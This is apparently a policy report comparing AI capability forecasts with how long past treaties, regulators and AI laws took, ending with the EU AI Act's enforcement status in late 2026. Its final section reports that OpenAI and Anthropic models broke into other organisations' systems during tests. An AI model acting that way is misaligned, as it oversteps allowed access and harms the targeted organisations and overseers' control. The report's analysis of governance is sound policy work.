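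One of the main uncertainties is how much effective compute each further step of automation needs. Across the range Kwa uses, going from 50% to 99% automation takes between about 1,000 and 240 million times as much effective compute. Kwa starts with methods improving fivefold a year and computing power growing 2.6-fold a year, which together increase effective compute 13-fold a year. If those rates continued, the step would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years. Automation would shorten this by speeding up research, and slower growth in chips after 2029 would lengthen it.

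Kwa made several deliberately conservative assumptions, including that AI never automates every task, and still concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or is deliberately slowed. But Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the model, based its inputs largely on educated guesses, and couldn't test it against past data because there was so little automation before 2025. The model also predates METR's assessment of Anthropic, which points to an earlier date.

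Large surveys of AI researchers have given much later dates. In 2023, 2,778 researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, 13 years earlier than a similar survey had found the year before. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the 2024 round, and its subtitle includes the phrase "sooner than we thought". A median that moves 13 years in one year is not much help in planning an agency. Analysts also have to construct the median from the few years and probabilities that each respondent gives. Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) explains that they make judgement calls both in fitting a curve to each person's answers and in combining the curves.

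The recent record suggests that these groups have underestimated AI progress. The median researcher in the 2024 survey expected AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although nobody had formally validated the result by late October. Todd, who sits on a forecasting panel and is therefore also assessing his own forecasts, finds that over 18 months superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the public underestimated progress most. He finds that AI experts underestimated it less, while heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

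Todd's panel comes from LEAP, a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Introducing LEAP*). Its members disagree widely. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most bullish quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040, while the least bullish quarter gave 30%. In a later round, the three groups forecast when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. All three groups expected AI to manage tasks of between three and four hours by the end of 2026, but models reached three hours in April.

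Wording can also mislead. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its first report after a mistake over a question that involved predicting other people's judgements. People who volunteer for AI forecasting surveys may also not be typical. Half of the respondents in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expected human-level AI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Their median forecasts for tests of AI research skills in 2025 were still mostly accurate, so an unrepresentative group can forecast accurately.

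The AI Futures Project's own scenario was too fast, so past errors don't justify simply moving every date earlier. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found measurable progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. More data may not settle the matter soon. The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should reduce the uncertainty on average, but that signs of slower progress could increase it by spreading the possible dates over more years. Measurement is also getting harder, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

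### Why a milestone is not a deadline

None of these dates marks the point when governing advanced AI would become impossible. A company could have a Superhuman AI Researcher on its own secure servers while a government could still inspect the company, make it publish its safety tests, or stop a release. A ban on dangerous models could also fail long before the milestone, if somebody released one that wasn't good at research.

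The forecasts do help in judging whether measures that must be in place before AI takes over AI research can be ready in time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that hardware for checking a treaty between rivals would take 5.5 to 8 years to develop and put into wide use. If work began now, the hardware would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Even the earliest of those dates is about the same as Kwa's median and years after the AI Futures Project's. A reporting law could be in place before either median if a legislature were willing to pass it.

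Most of the dates also rest on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down. They are estimates of how long governments have if they do nothing, which is the right starting point for deciding whether to act. If governments do slow AI down, the dates will be too early.

### The view that people and organisations set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they dispute how fast this will change society. They expect the speed of human and organisational change to hold back AI's effects more than any limit on what AI can do. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so patients won't benefit much faster until somebody finds a safe way to shorten the trials. The argument develops one from Narayanan and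 Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

Todd thinks almost everyone underestimated AI's capabilities, but notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026) summarises an assessment that found the *AI 2027* scenario largely right about coding, hacking, revenue and data centre spending, but badly wrong in its social, economic and regulatory forecasts.

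It is less clear that AI research faces the same delays. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended ones. In their own tests, frontier agents tried to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This result and METR's finding could both be right despite seeming to conflict, because an agent that can't write a good paper alone may still help a team run its experiments much faster. An AI company can also start using its own models as soon as they work, whereas a hospital has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators.

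If Kapoor and colleagues are right, governments have longer to write rules for AI in medicine, law or employment, since those uses will spread gradually, but not necessarily longer to control the development of dangerous models. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want to make society more resilient instead of relying on alignment and on keeping models out of the wrong hands. Barnett thinks it would be too late for a halt once dangerous models were widely available. They disagree largely about how well society could cope after that, a question that forecasting AI capabilities can't settle.

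### Whether experts think governments will be ready

The most detailed survey on this question is a policy Delphi that the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki ran in mid-2024, reported in *Governing rapid technological change*. Of the 203 people invited, 29 took part, with 22 answering the first round, 19 the second and 12 both. They were mostly academics, EU policymakers and staff of think tanks and NGOs. Only two people from industry answered the first round, and one answered the second.

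In the first round, 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. Only 28% thought robust global instruments likely by the end of the decade, although 86% thought them desirable. In a group of 22, 28% is about six people, so the figure would move by nine points if two people changed their answers.

In the second round, the experts assessed ways to keep the EU's AI Act from going out of date. Money and staff for enforcement ranked first, with 84% rating them important, ahead of powers to amend the rules and well ahead of "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out products under supervision. The experts disagreed on whether the European AI Office would become a powerful enforcer. Four-fifths opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation, but a panel with more people from industry might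 have answered differently. That objection applies less to the finding about enforcement, since companies also want to know how officials will apply the law.

In a classic Delphi study, participants see the group's answers and can revise their own. In this one, Demos Helsinki shared only general findings from the first round and added new participants for the second, because it wanted a range of policy options more than a consensus. The study is therefore effectively two small, linked surveys of what some European experts believed in 2024, before most of the AI Act applied.

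A larger and more recent survey suggests that the pessimism has lasted. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reported the views of foreign policy experts on AI and world order in 2035. They disagreed on almost everything, but almost all thought governments were failing to keep pace. The two surveys can't show a trend because they asked different people different questions. Both panels agreed that governments are behind, but that doesn't show how far behind they are or which institutions could still catch up.

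More than half of the AI researchers in a survey described by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, favour slowing or stopping frontier development, but forecasters think a long slowdown unlikely. Macroscopic Ventures asked a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, how likely deliberate "pacing" was to delay TED-AI. *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* (Oscar, December 2026) gives the panel's combined estimate as a 19% chance of a delay of a year or more. That includes voluntary restraint by companies, so the chance of governments imposing such a delay can be no higher.

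Four of the eight forecasters gave a 25% to 30% chance that the US government would cause a delay of at least a month, and the other four gave 55% to 70%. Those with the lower estimates tended to expect TED-AI sooner. The forecasters thought state governments were more likely than the federal government to attempt a slowdown but less able to cause a long one. Many expected that industry-wide restraint would require government action, and that a catastrophe would make such action more likely.

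Oscar calculates that adding the panel's expected delays to the AI Futures Project's forecasts makes the median date for TED-AI 7 to 9 months later. This assumes that a slowdown is equally likely however soon TED-AI would otherwise arrive, but the split among the forecasters gives some reason to doubt that. The forecasters disagreed even more about whether a delay could last, with estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would stretch to two ranging from 17% to 80%. This was largely because they disagreed about how fast China would catch up and whether it would agree to slow down too.

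## How long earlier regulators and treaties took

If the forecasters are right, AI could take over most AI research between 2027 and the early 2030s. Governments have built some institutions in less time than that would allow, but others took more than a decade. The ten cases in the table include both. "Decision" means the first formal step by somebody with the power to act, such as a bill, an invitation to a conference or the opening of talks. "First operation" means when the rules became binding or an agency or its inspectors started work.

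| Case | Trigger | Decision | Legal mandate | First operation | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Announcement of Moscow talks, June 1963 | Signature, August 1963 | Entry into force, October 1963 | 4 months |
| US airport security agency | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Bills in Congress, September 2001 | Act of November 2001 | Takeover of screening, February 2002 | 5 months |
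| US Atomic Energy Commission | Hiroshima, August 1945 | Truman's message to Congress, October 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 | Takeover from the army, January 1947 | 1 year 3 months |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Naval race after the First World War | US invitation, July 1921 | Signature, February 1922 | Entry into force, August 1923 | 2 years 1 month |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Discovery of the ozone hole, May 1985 | Opening of talks, December 1986 | Adoption, September 1987; in force January 1989 | First limits, July 1989 | 2 years 7 months |
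| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Covid-19, early 2020 | Negotiating body, December 2021 | Adoption, May 2025; not yet open for signature | None yet | 5 years so far |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Cuban missile crisis; China's first bomb, 1964 | First US draft, August 1965 | Signature, July 1968; in force March 1970 | First safeguards agreement under the treaty, February 1972 | 6 years 6 months |
| IAEA | Hiroshima, August 1945 | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | Approval of Statute, October 1956; in force July 1957 | First inspection, 1962 | 8 to 9 years |
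| START, on long-range nuclear weapons | Nuclear build-up of the 1970s | Opening of talks, June 1982 | Signature, July 1991; in force December 1994 | First inspections, March 1995 | 12 years 8 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Gas attacks in the Iran-Iraq War, 1980s | Full negotiating mandate, 1984 | Signature, January 1993; in force April 1997 | First inspections, June 1997 | About 13 years |

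Every case with international inspectors took more than six years, and the three quick treaties had none. Navies could count one another's battleships, governments could detect most atmospheric nuclear tests from far away, and members of the Montreal Protocol reported their own production of the chemicals it limited.

The starting dates are debatable, and some of them greatly change how long the process appears to have taken. The test-ban treaty took four months by one count, but nearly five years if counted from the start of talks in October 1958. Chemists warned about the ozone layer in 1974, fifteen years before the first limits.

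### Where the time went in the fast cases

Congress created the Transportation Security Administration, which handles airport security, 69 days after the attacks of 11 September. Congress spent much of that time arguing about whether screeners should be federal employees. The agency took over screening 90 days later, at first by paying the private companies that already did the work. By the law's deadline of 19 November 2002, a year after the agency was created, it had put federal screeners in more than 400 airports. The agency needed almost no time to learn how to inspect, because airports already had metal detectors, X-ray machines and procedures for using them.

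The haste raised the cost of one recruiting contract from about $104 million to $741 million. A government that thought AI was an emergency might accept that sort of waste, but money would not give its new inspectors a reliable test for dangerous models.

The Atomic Energy Commission also inherited an existing operation, including the laboratories, factories and staff of the wartime Manhattan Project. Congress had spent most of the ten months after Truman's message arguing about how much control the military should have. The act that created the commission also set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee it. That committee is a precedent for the joint congressional committee on AI proposed in 2026. An AI regulator would inherit much less than the commission did. Some governments have testing institutes with useful staff and methods,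 but private companies own the leading models and employ most of the people who understand them.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty was also quick, but because it left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished it in ten days in July 1963, after years of deadlock over how many inspections each side would allow on its territory. The Americans had wanted at least seven a year and the Soviets had offered three. The United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground for decades. Governments could probably agree on AI quickly too, if they were willing to cover only what they can already detect without inspections.

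### Where the time went at the IAEA

The IAEA's 8 to 9 years don't include a failed first attempt. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. In *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Goldschmidt (1977) says these early efforts failed in 1948, and that more than ten years passed between the first idea of international control and the agency's Statute.

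Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. The Soviet Union objected at first. According to the IAEA (2016), 81 nations unanimously approved the agency's Statute on 23 October 1956, and the Statute entered into force on 29 July 1957. World Nuclear News' *IAEA celebrates 60th anniversary* (2017) reports that 26 countries had ratified it by then. Agreement on the Statute took nearly three years, and bringing it into force took another nine months.

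More than half of the lead time was still to come. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, dates the IAEA's first safeguards to 1959, on a Japanese research reactor and its fuel, and its first inspection to 1962, when inspectors checked the design of a small reactor in Norway. The agency could inspect only where a state had accepted safeguards. In its early years its main job was to promote nuclear energy, which helped it attract members. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which compares international security agreements, finds that they often offer benefits to states that join, and suggests that AI agreements could do the same. The IAEA's history suggests that an agency can attract members this way well before it can inspect them.

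The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave inspectors a much wider mandate in 1970, but the IAEA then had to negotiate a separate safeguards agreement with each state without nuclear weapons. Richer countries took an average of 9.4 years from joining the treaty to having an agreement in force (Guest, 2023, *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*). Even then, inspectors mostly checked sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme. The IAEA's board approved a stronger model agreement in 1997, forty years after the agency was founded.

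The Chemical Weapons Convention was slow at a different stage, taking more than four years after signing to enter into force. Inspections then began within about two months, because a preparatory commission had been hiring and training inspectors in the meantime. A similar commission for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations that has detected North Korea's tests, even though the treaty has never entered into force. These cases suggest that governments could save years by starting to prepare for inspections of AI data centres before they agree on a treaty.

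Most of the time spent on the WHO Pandemic Agreement so far has gone into negotiating it. After Covid-19 prompted talks, governments set up a negotiating body in December 2021 and had a text by 16 April 2025, after 13 formal rounds, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*. They left the question of how to share dangerous pathogens, and the vaccines and drugs that companies develop from them, to an annex. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished (WHO, 2026). In November, WHO's members were still negotiating the annex and aiming to finish it by May 2027, as WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports. The agreement will then need 60 ratifications.

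### How the superpowers came to accept inspection

Negotiations for START, the treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, went on intermittently for nine years, according to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The treaty let each side send inspectors to the other's missile bases and bomber airfields, and post monitors permanently outside missile factories. For most of the Cold War, Soviet leaders had dismissed this kind of access as spying. Earlier treaties relied mainly on satellites, which can count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile.

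The Soviet Union stopped attending the talks at the end of 1983 and returned in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. In 1986 it accepted compulsory inspections of military exercises in Europe. The following year it signed the INF Treaty on shorter-range missiles, which allowed inspections of missile sites and permanent monitors at one factory in each country. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits such joint work with helping to advance arms control despite intense rivalry.

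American negotiators had demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, but once the Soviet Union seemed willing to agree, the United States backed away from the demand, partly because it didn't want Soviet inspectors at its own sensitive sites. AI companies and their governments would probably have the same second thoughts about letting foreigners near their models.

Politics took up most of START's lead time. The Soviet Union collapsed five months after the signing and left nuclear weapons in four countries, so the treaty did not enter into force until December 1994. Inspections began three months later. Under the INF Treaty, inspections began one month after entry into force in 1988, because the United States had created an inspection agency that January. The first INF inspections came 6 years 7 months after talks opened in 1981, and 3 years 4 months after the Soviet return to talks in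 1985. If the United States and China began talks now and moved at START's pace, the first inspections would take place in 2039. At the INF pace counted from 1985, they would take place in spring 2030.

### What larger samples show

Guest, then at the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated how long the United States and China would need to agree on rules for large AI training runs. Guest took the average negotiating time for each of five groups of earlier agreements and weighted the averages by relevance.

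| Group | Average time (years) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet and US-Russian nuclear arms control | 3.4 | 10% |
| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | 3.9 | 20% |
| Richer countries' IAEA safeguards agreements | 9.4 | 20% |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 2.9 | 20% |
| Multilateral security agreements that a great power proposed | 3.2 | 30% |

The weighted average is about 4.5 years, or 3.3 without the safeguards agreements. Unlike the rest, the safeguards figures measure the time from when a country joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty to when its safeguards agreement enters into force.

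Guest adjusted the average to about four years, with a range of two to eight, mainly because frightened leaders would negotiate faster. Those years are counted from when policymakers and the public in both countries have become very worried about extreme risks from AI. Even then, with campaigners pushing hard, Guest put the chance of serious negotiations at 40%. If they were that worried today, the central estimate would put a signed agreement at the end of 2030.

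Guest also thought it 70% likely that, within six months of signature, the rules would be in force or countries would mostly be following them. Past agreements have usually taken longer. Knowledge Ecology International's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* lists 50 agreements. The median time from signature to entry into force was 1.86 years for the 21 on various subjects and 3.56 years for the 29 on intellectual property. The intellectual property agreements needed a median of only five countries to ratify them, compared with 20 for the others, so requiring fewer ratifications doesn't guarantee speed. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020).

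Countries sometimes act on a treaty before it enters into force. Negotiators finished two copyright treaties for the internet in December 1996, and Knowledge Ecology International notes that the US Congress passed a law to implement them in October 1998, more than three years before they took effect. Guest's six months might be right for a few determined governments, even if the formalities took longer.

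The number of countries also affects how long negotiations take. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009 and found that talks lasted longer when more countries took part and when the countries came from different regions. This favours starting with only the United States and China, though few of the countries in the sample were military rivals.

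All these figures leave out the time before formal talks, a limitation Guest acknowledges. The intensive final negotiations for the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, for example, lasted about a year, but a witness told Canada's parliament that they followed initial discussions from around 2000 and a further ten years of work (openparliament.ca).

A later forecast, *How long will reaching a risk awareness moment and CHARTS*, used Guest's figure of four years and estimated at least a 40% chance that an agreement would come in time to matter. That estimate relied on a review of forecasts whose median date for AI that would transform the economy was 2045. Forecasters now expect AI to automate AI research more than a decade before that, so the same reasoning would now give a much lower chance.

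Speed is also a poor measure of success, since negotiators in a hurry may be tempted to drop enforcement first. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) classified 128 arms control agreements signed between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight of any kind. A study summarised by Democracy Without Borders questions whether treaties without enforcement mechanisms are worth the effort, except in trade and finance.

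### Whether institutions need a crisis

*Architecture Without an Architect?* also cites the League of Nations, which followed the First World War, and the United Nations, which followed the Second, as evidence that major change in global institutions needs a crisis. Leicht's March 2025 essay, *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, makes a narrower argument based on national interests. The naval race between the victors of the First World War was ruinously expensive, yet it continued for years after the armistice. Leicht argues that it stopped only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. Governments received invitations to the Washington conference in July 1921 and signed the treaty seven months later.

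Leicht concludes that governments are very unlikely to agree on AI before it causes trouble. The United States could regulate its own companies without anyone's help, so it has little to gain from a treaty. Inspections would force both great powers to reveal secrets about their models, and smaller countries have no leverage over either. Governments also disagree about how important AI is, and they will keep changing their minds. A deal negotiated as consumer protection may collapse when ministers start to see AI as a national security issue. Leicht thinks this nearly happened to the European Union's AI Act.

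Leicht instead expects governments to react to emergencies with narrow agreements. The model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which dealt with one danger from one country and had American, Chinese and Russian support, though it didn't last. Leicht wants experts to draft short, separable proposals now for leaders to use at a crisis meeting. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) similarly recommends "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks that governments could adopt rapidly after an AI crisis. Leicht also warns that such meetings can go badly wrong, as at Versailles in 1919, where leaders set aside expert advice because of popular anger at Germany.

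Some treaties and laws came about without a crisis. Countries with competing claims and interests in Antarctica agreed in 1959 to keep it free of military bases and to let one another inspect their stations. In 1967 the superpowers banned nuclear weapons from orbit before either had stationed any there. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, well before ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday politics.

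Leicht could reply that these agreements required the great powers to give up little. Neither superpower badly wanted bases in Antarctica, whereas both the United States and China want the best AI. The Montreal Protocol is harder to explain this way, because the chemicals it restricted were in refrigerators and spray cans all over the world. *Architecture Without an Architect?* cites the protocol as proof that swift action is sometimes possible. But the ozone hole was alarming, and DuPont, the leading manufacturer, had come to support international limits by 1986, with substitutes in prospect. This history fits Leicht's theory about interests better than a theory about disasters, and it suggests that safer technology can change the interests without anybody being hurt.

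Wan and colleagues suggest a way to make treaties when great powers are reluctant. In 2007 a group of states left a stalled UN forum to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, with a two-year deadline and no national veto, and 111 states eventually signed it. The United States, Russia and China did not join. According to Wan and colleagues, the ban has still made the weapons more embarrassing to use, although Russia and Ukraine have both used them. This approach might be worth copying for autonomous weapons, but it would do much less to control frontier models, because American and Chinese companies build most of them.

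A crisis isn't enough by itself either. Hiroshima led to the Baruch Plan, which failed, and only years later to the IAEA. Wan and colleagues think inspection needs mutual trust at a time of high mutual vulnerability. They count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. Each superpower had a great deal to lose from undetected cheating by the other, and was willing to be inspected in return for inspections of its rival. "Trust" may be the wrong word for this, since countries that trusted each other would have little need for inspectors.

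A crisis also speeds up some stages much more than others. After the attacks of 2001, agreement on airport security took only ten weeks. But at the IAEA, more than half of the lead time came after states had approved and ratified the Statute, when the agency had to get access to reactors and learn how to inspect them. If governments act on AI only after a disaster, they will save the most time by having inspectors and tested methods ready beforehand.

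### How far the nuclear comparison carries

Five of the ten cases in the table concern nuclear technology, and researchers on AI governance draw on the same history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that do so. These works consistently mention that AI is software and harder to monitor than uranium, that it is developing faster than nuclear technology did, that private companies dominate it whereas governments once controlled nuclear research, and that there is no consensus about its dangers like the one after Hiroshima.

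Most of these differences would make an AI treaty slower than a nuclear one. Governments that disagree about the danger will take longer to start, and inspectors will take longer to learn how to check software. Faster progress could make the terms obsolete during the talks. Other differences could make a treaty faster. Mauricio Baker, in one of the reviewed works, argues that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms if it focused on chips and if governments prepared early. *Governing dual-use technologies* raises the possibility that AI itself could help with verification.

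Hatz thinks the history is still useful despite the differences, because researchers also use it to learn what to avoid. Several partly blame the Baruch Plan's failure on Soviet fears that it would preserve the American lead, and one warns that an AI agreement that locked in one country's advantage would look just as unfair to its rivals. The same researcher argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. The United States and China have no comparable shared understanding about AI.

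The works also acknowledge that history can't directly show what would have happened under different conditions. Nuclear weapons are a single case, and nobody can test whether a less suspicious Stalin or a more generous American offer would have changed the outcome in the 1940s.

Survivorship bias is a more serious problem for estimates of lead time, because they include only treaties that governments finished. They leave out the Baruch Plan and the inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, which, as Wan and colleagues recall, major powers blocked in 2001. Guest looked hard for data on what share of proposed agreements countries conclude and found none. A government that relied on average lead times to plan an AI treaty would therefore be ignoring the chance that negotiations fail.

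## How long AI laws have taken so far

Governments have now written enough AI rules to show how long the process takes. The table shows the time from the first published proposal to the date when an authority gained, or is due to gain, the power to enforce the rules.

| Measure | Proposed | Adopted | Enforceable | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: generative AI measures | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months |
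| China: labelling of AI content | September 2024 | March 2025 | September 2025 | Nearly 1 year |
| US: reporting under Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | October 2023 | January 2024; revoked January 2025 | 3 months |
| California: SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| New York: RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
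| EU AI Act: high-risk uses, such as hiring | April 2021 | May 2024 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU AI Act: high-risk AI inside regulated products | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |
| EU: Digital Omnibus on AI | November 2025 | June 2026 | July 2026 | 8 months |
| UK: frontier AI bill | Promised July 2024 | | | No draft by the end of 2025 |

The measures differ greatly in strength. Some only make companies publish documents, while the EU can order a company to withdraw a model from the market.

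### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 as a law about the uses of AI. The draft banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and set requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and include all of today's frontier models.

Those rules came later, in stages. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, agreed its position on 6 December 2022. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement* records that this text had a new section on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that people can use for many purposes. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days earlier, so the governments must have noticed the lack of such rules before the public had heard of the product. The rules for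 general-purpose models became enforceable 3 years 8 months after the Council agreed its text, and that interval is a fairer measure of how long the EU needs to regulate frontier developers.

The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 and reached a political agreement with the Council that December, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024). The new rules for general-purpose models nearly prevented the agreement. In November, France, Germany and Italy had argued that developers of these models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Under the compromise, all the developers have to document their models, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" also have to assess and reduce the danger of large-scale harm. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations of training compute, a tenth of the threshold that Belfield saw emerging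 as the standard. The Commission can change the Act's threshold without a new law.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but it left the details of how companies should assess and reduce risk to a code of practice. Independent experts began drafting the code that autumn, with about a thousand participants. The experts missed their May 2025 deadline and published the code on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

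The Commission then had to wait another year before it could enforce them. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that during that year, developers already had to notify the Commission of the most advanced models and reduce the risks from them. Officials discussed compliance with the companies and learned about their practices. Most of the relevant companies signed the code, though Meta refused. But until August 2026, the Commission could not fine a company for ignoring the rules.

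### How the Digital Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk uses

The rules for high-risk uses depended on technical standards that would specify, for example, how accurate a hiring system must be and how a company should document it. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards organisations to deliver these by April 2025, but the standards weren't ready by then.

National governments were late too. They had until 2 August 2025 to designate the authorities that would enforce most of the Act. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission of their single contact points, according to a briefing from the European Parliament's think tank cited in Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The Commission itself was supposed to set up a scientific panel by August 2025 but did not appoint the members until June 2026, as its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) reports.

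In September 2025 the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, still opposed delaying the AI Act (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*). Two months later the European Commission proposed a delay in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission at first wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support tools, but the final law has fixed dates. Rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and rules for AI inside products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

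The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made these changes, attributes them to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. That explanation fits the dates but omits the political pressure for a delay. In July 2025 more than forty chief executives of European companies had asked for a two-year pause, and the EU had become more worried about falling behind the United States and China. The late standards gave politicians who already wanted a delay a good reason for one.

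The amendments took effect about eight months after they were proposed. Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, notes that they appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July, just before the old deadline of 2 August. The institutions that took more than three years to pass the Act could therefore legislate quickly when a deadline was close and most of the work was changing dates. The delay did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which began on time.

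### What the EU can enforce in December 2026

The AI Act now applies in part. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the European Commission's *AI Act* page together give the current position:

- Eight prohibitions have applied since February 2025, including those on social scoring and on emotion recognition at work. A ninth, on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, began on 2 December 2026.
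- The duties of developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.
- Chatbots have had to tell users that they are AI since August 2026. Developers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content.
- The rules for high-risk uses do not apply yet.

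The systemic-risk rules cover dangers including loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). To enforce them, the Commission's AI Office can demand information, get access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which for Alphabet would be over €9 billion. The unit that evaluates models started with 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

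So far the AI Office has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies, and *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) calls them a preliminary step before any formal investigation. By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had fined a developer or ordered a model off the market. Four months is short for a case of this kind, so the lack of fines is weak evidence of whether the Commission is willing to impose them.

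The first hard case may depend on what the law covers. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites the Euronews report, the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen has said that the office requested information about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

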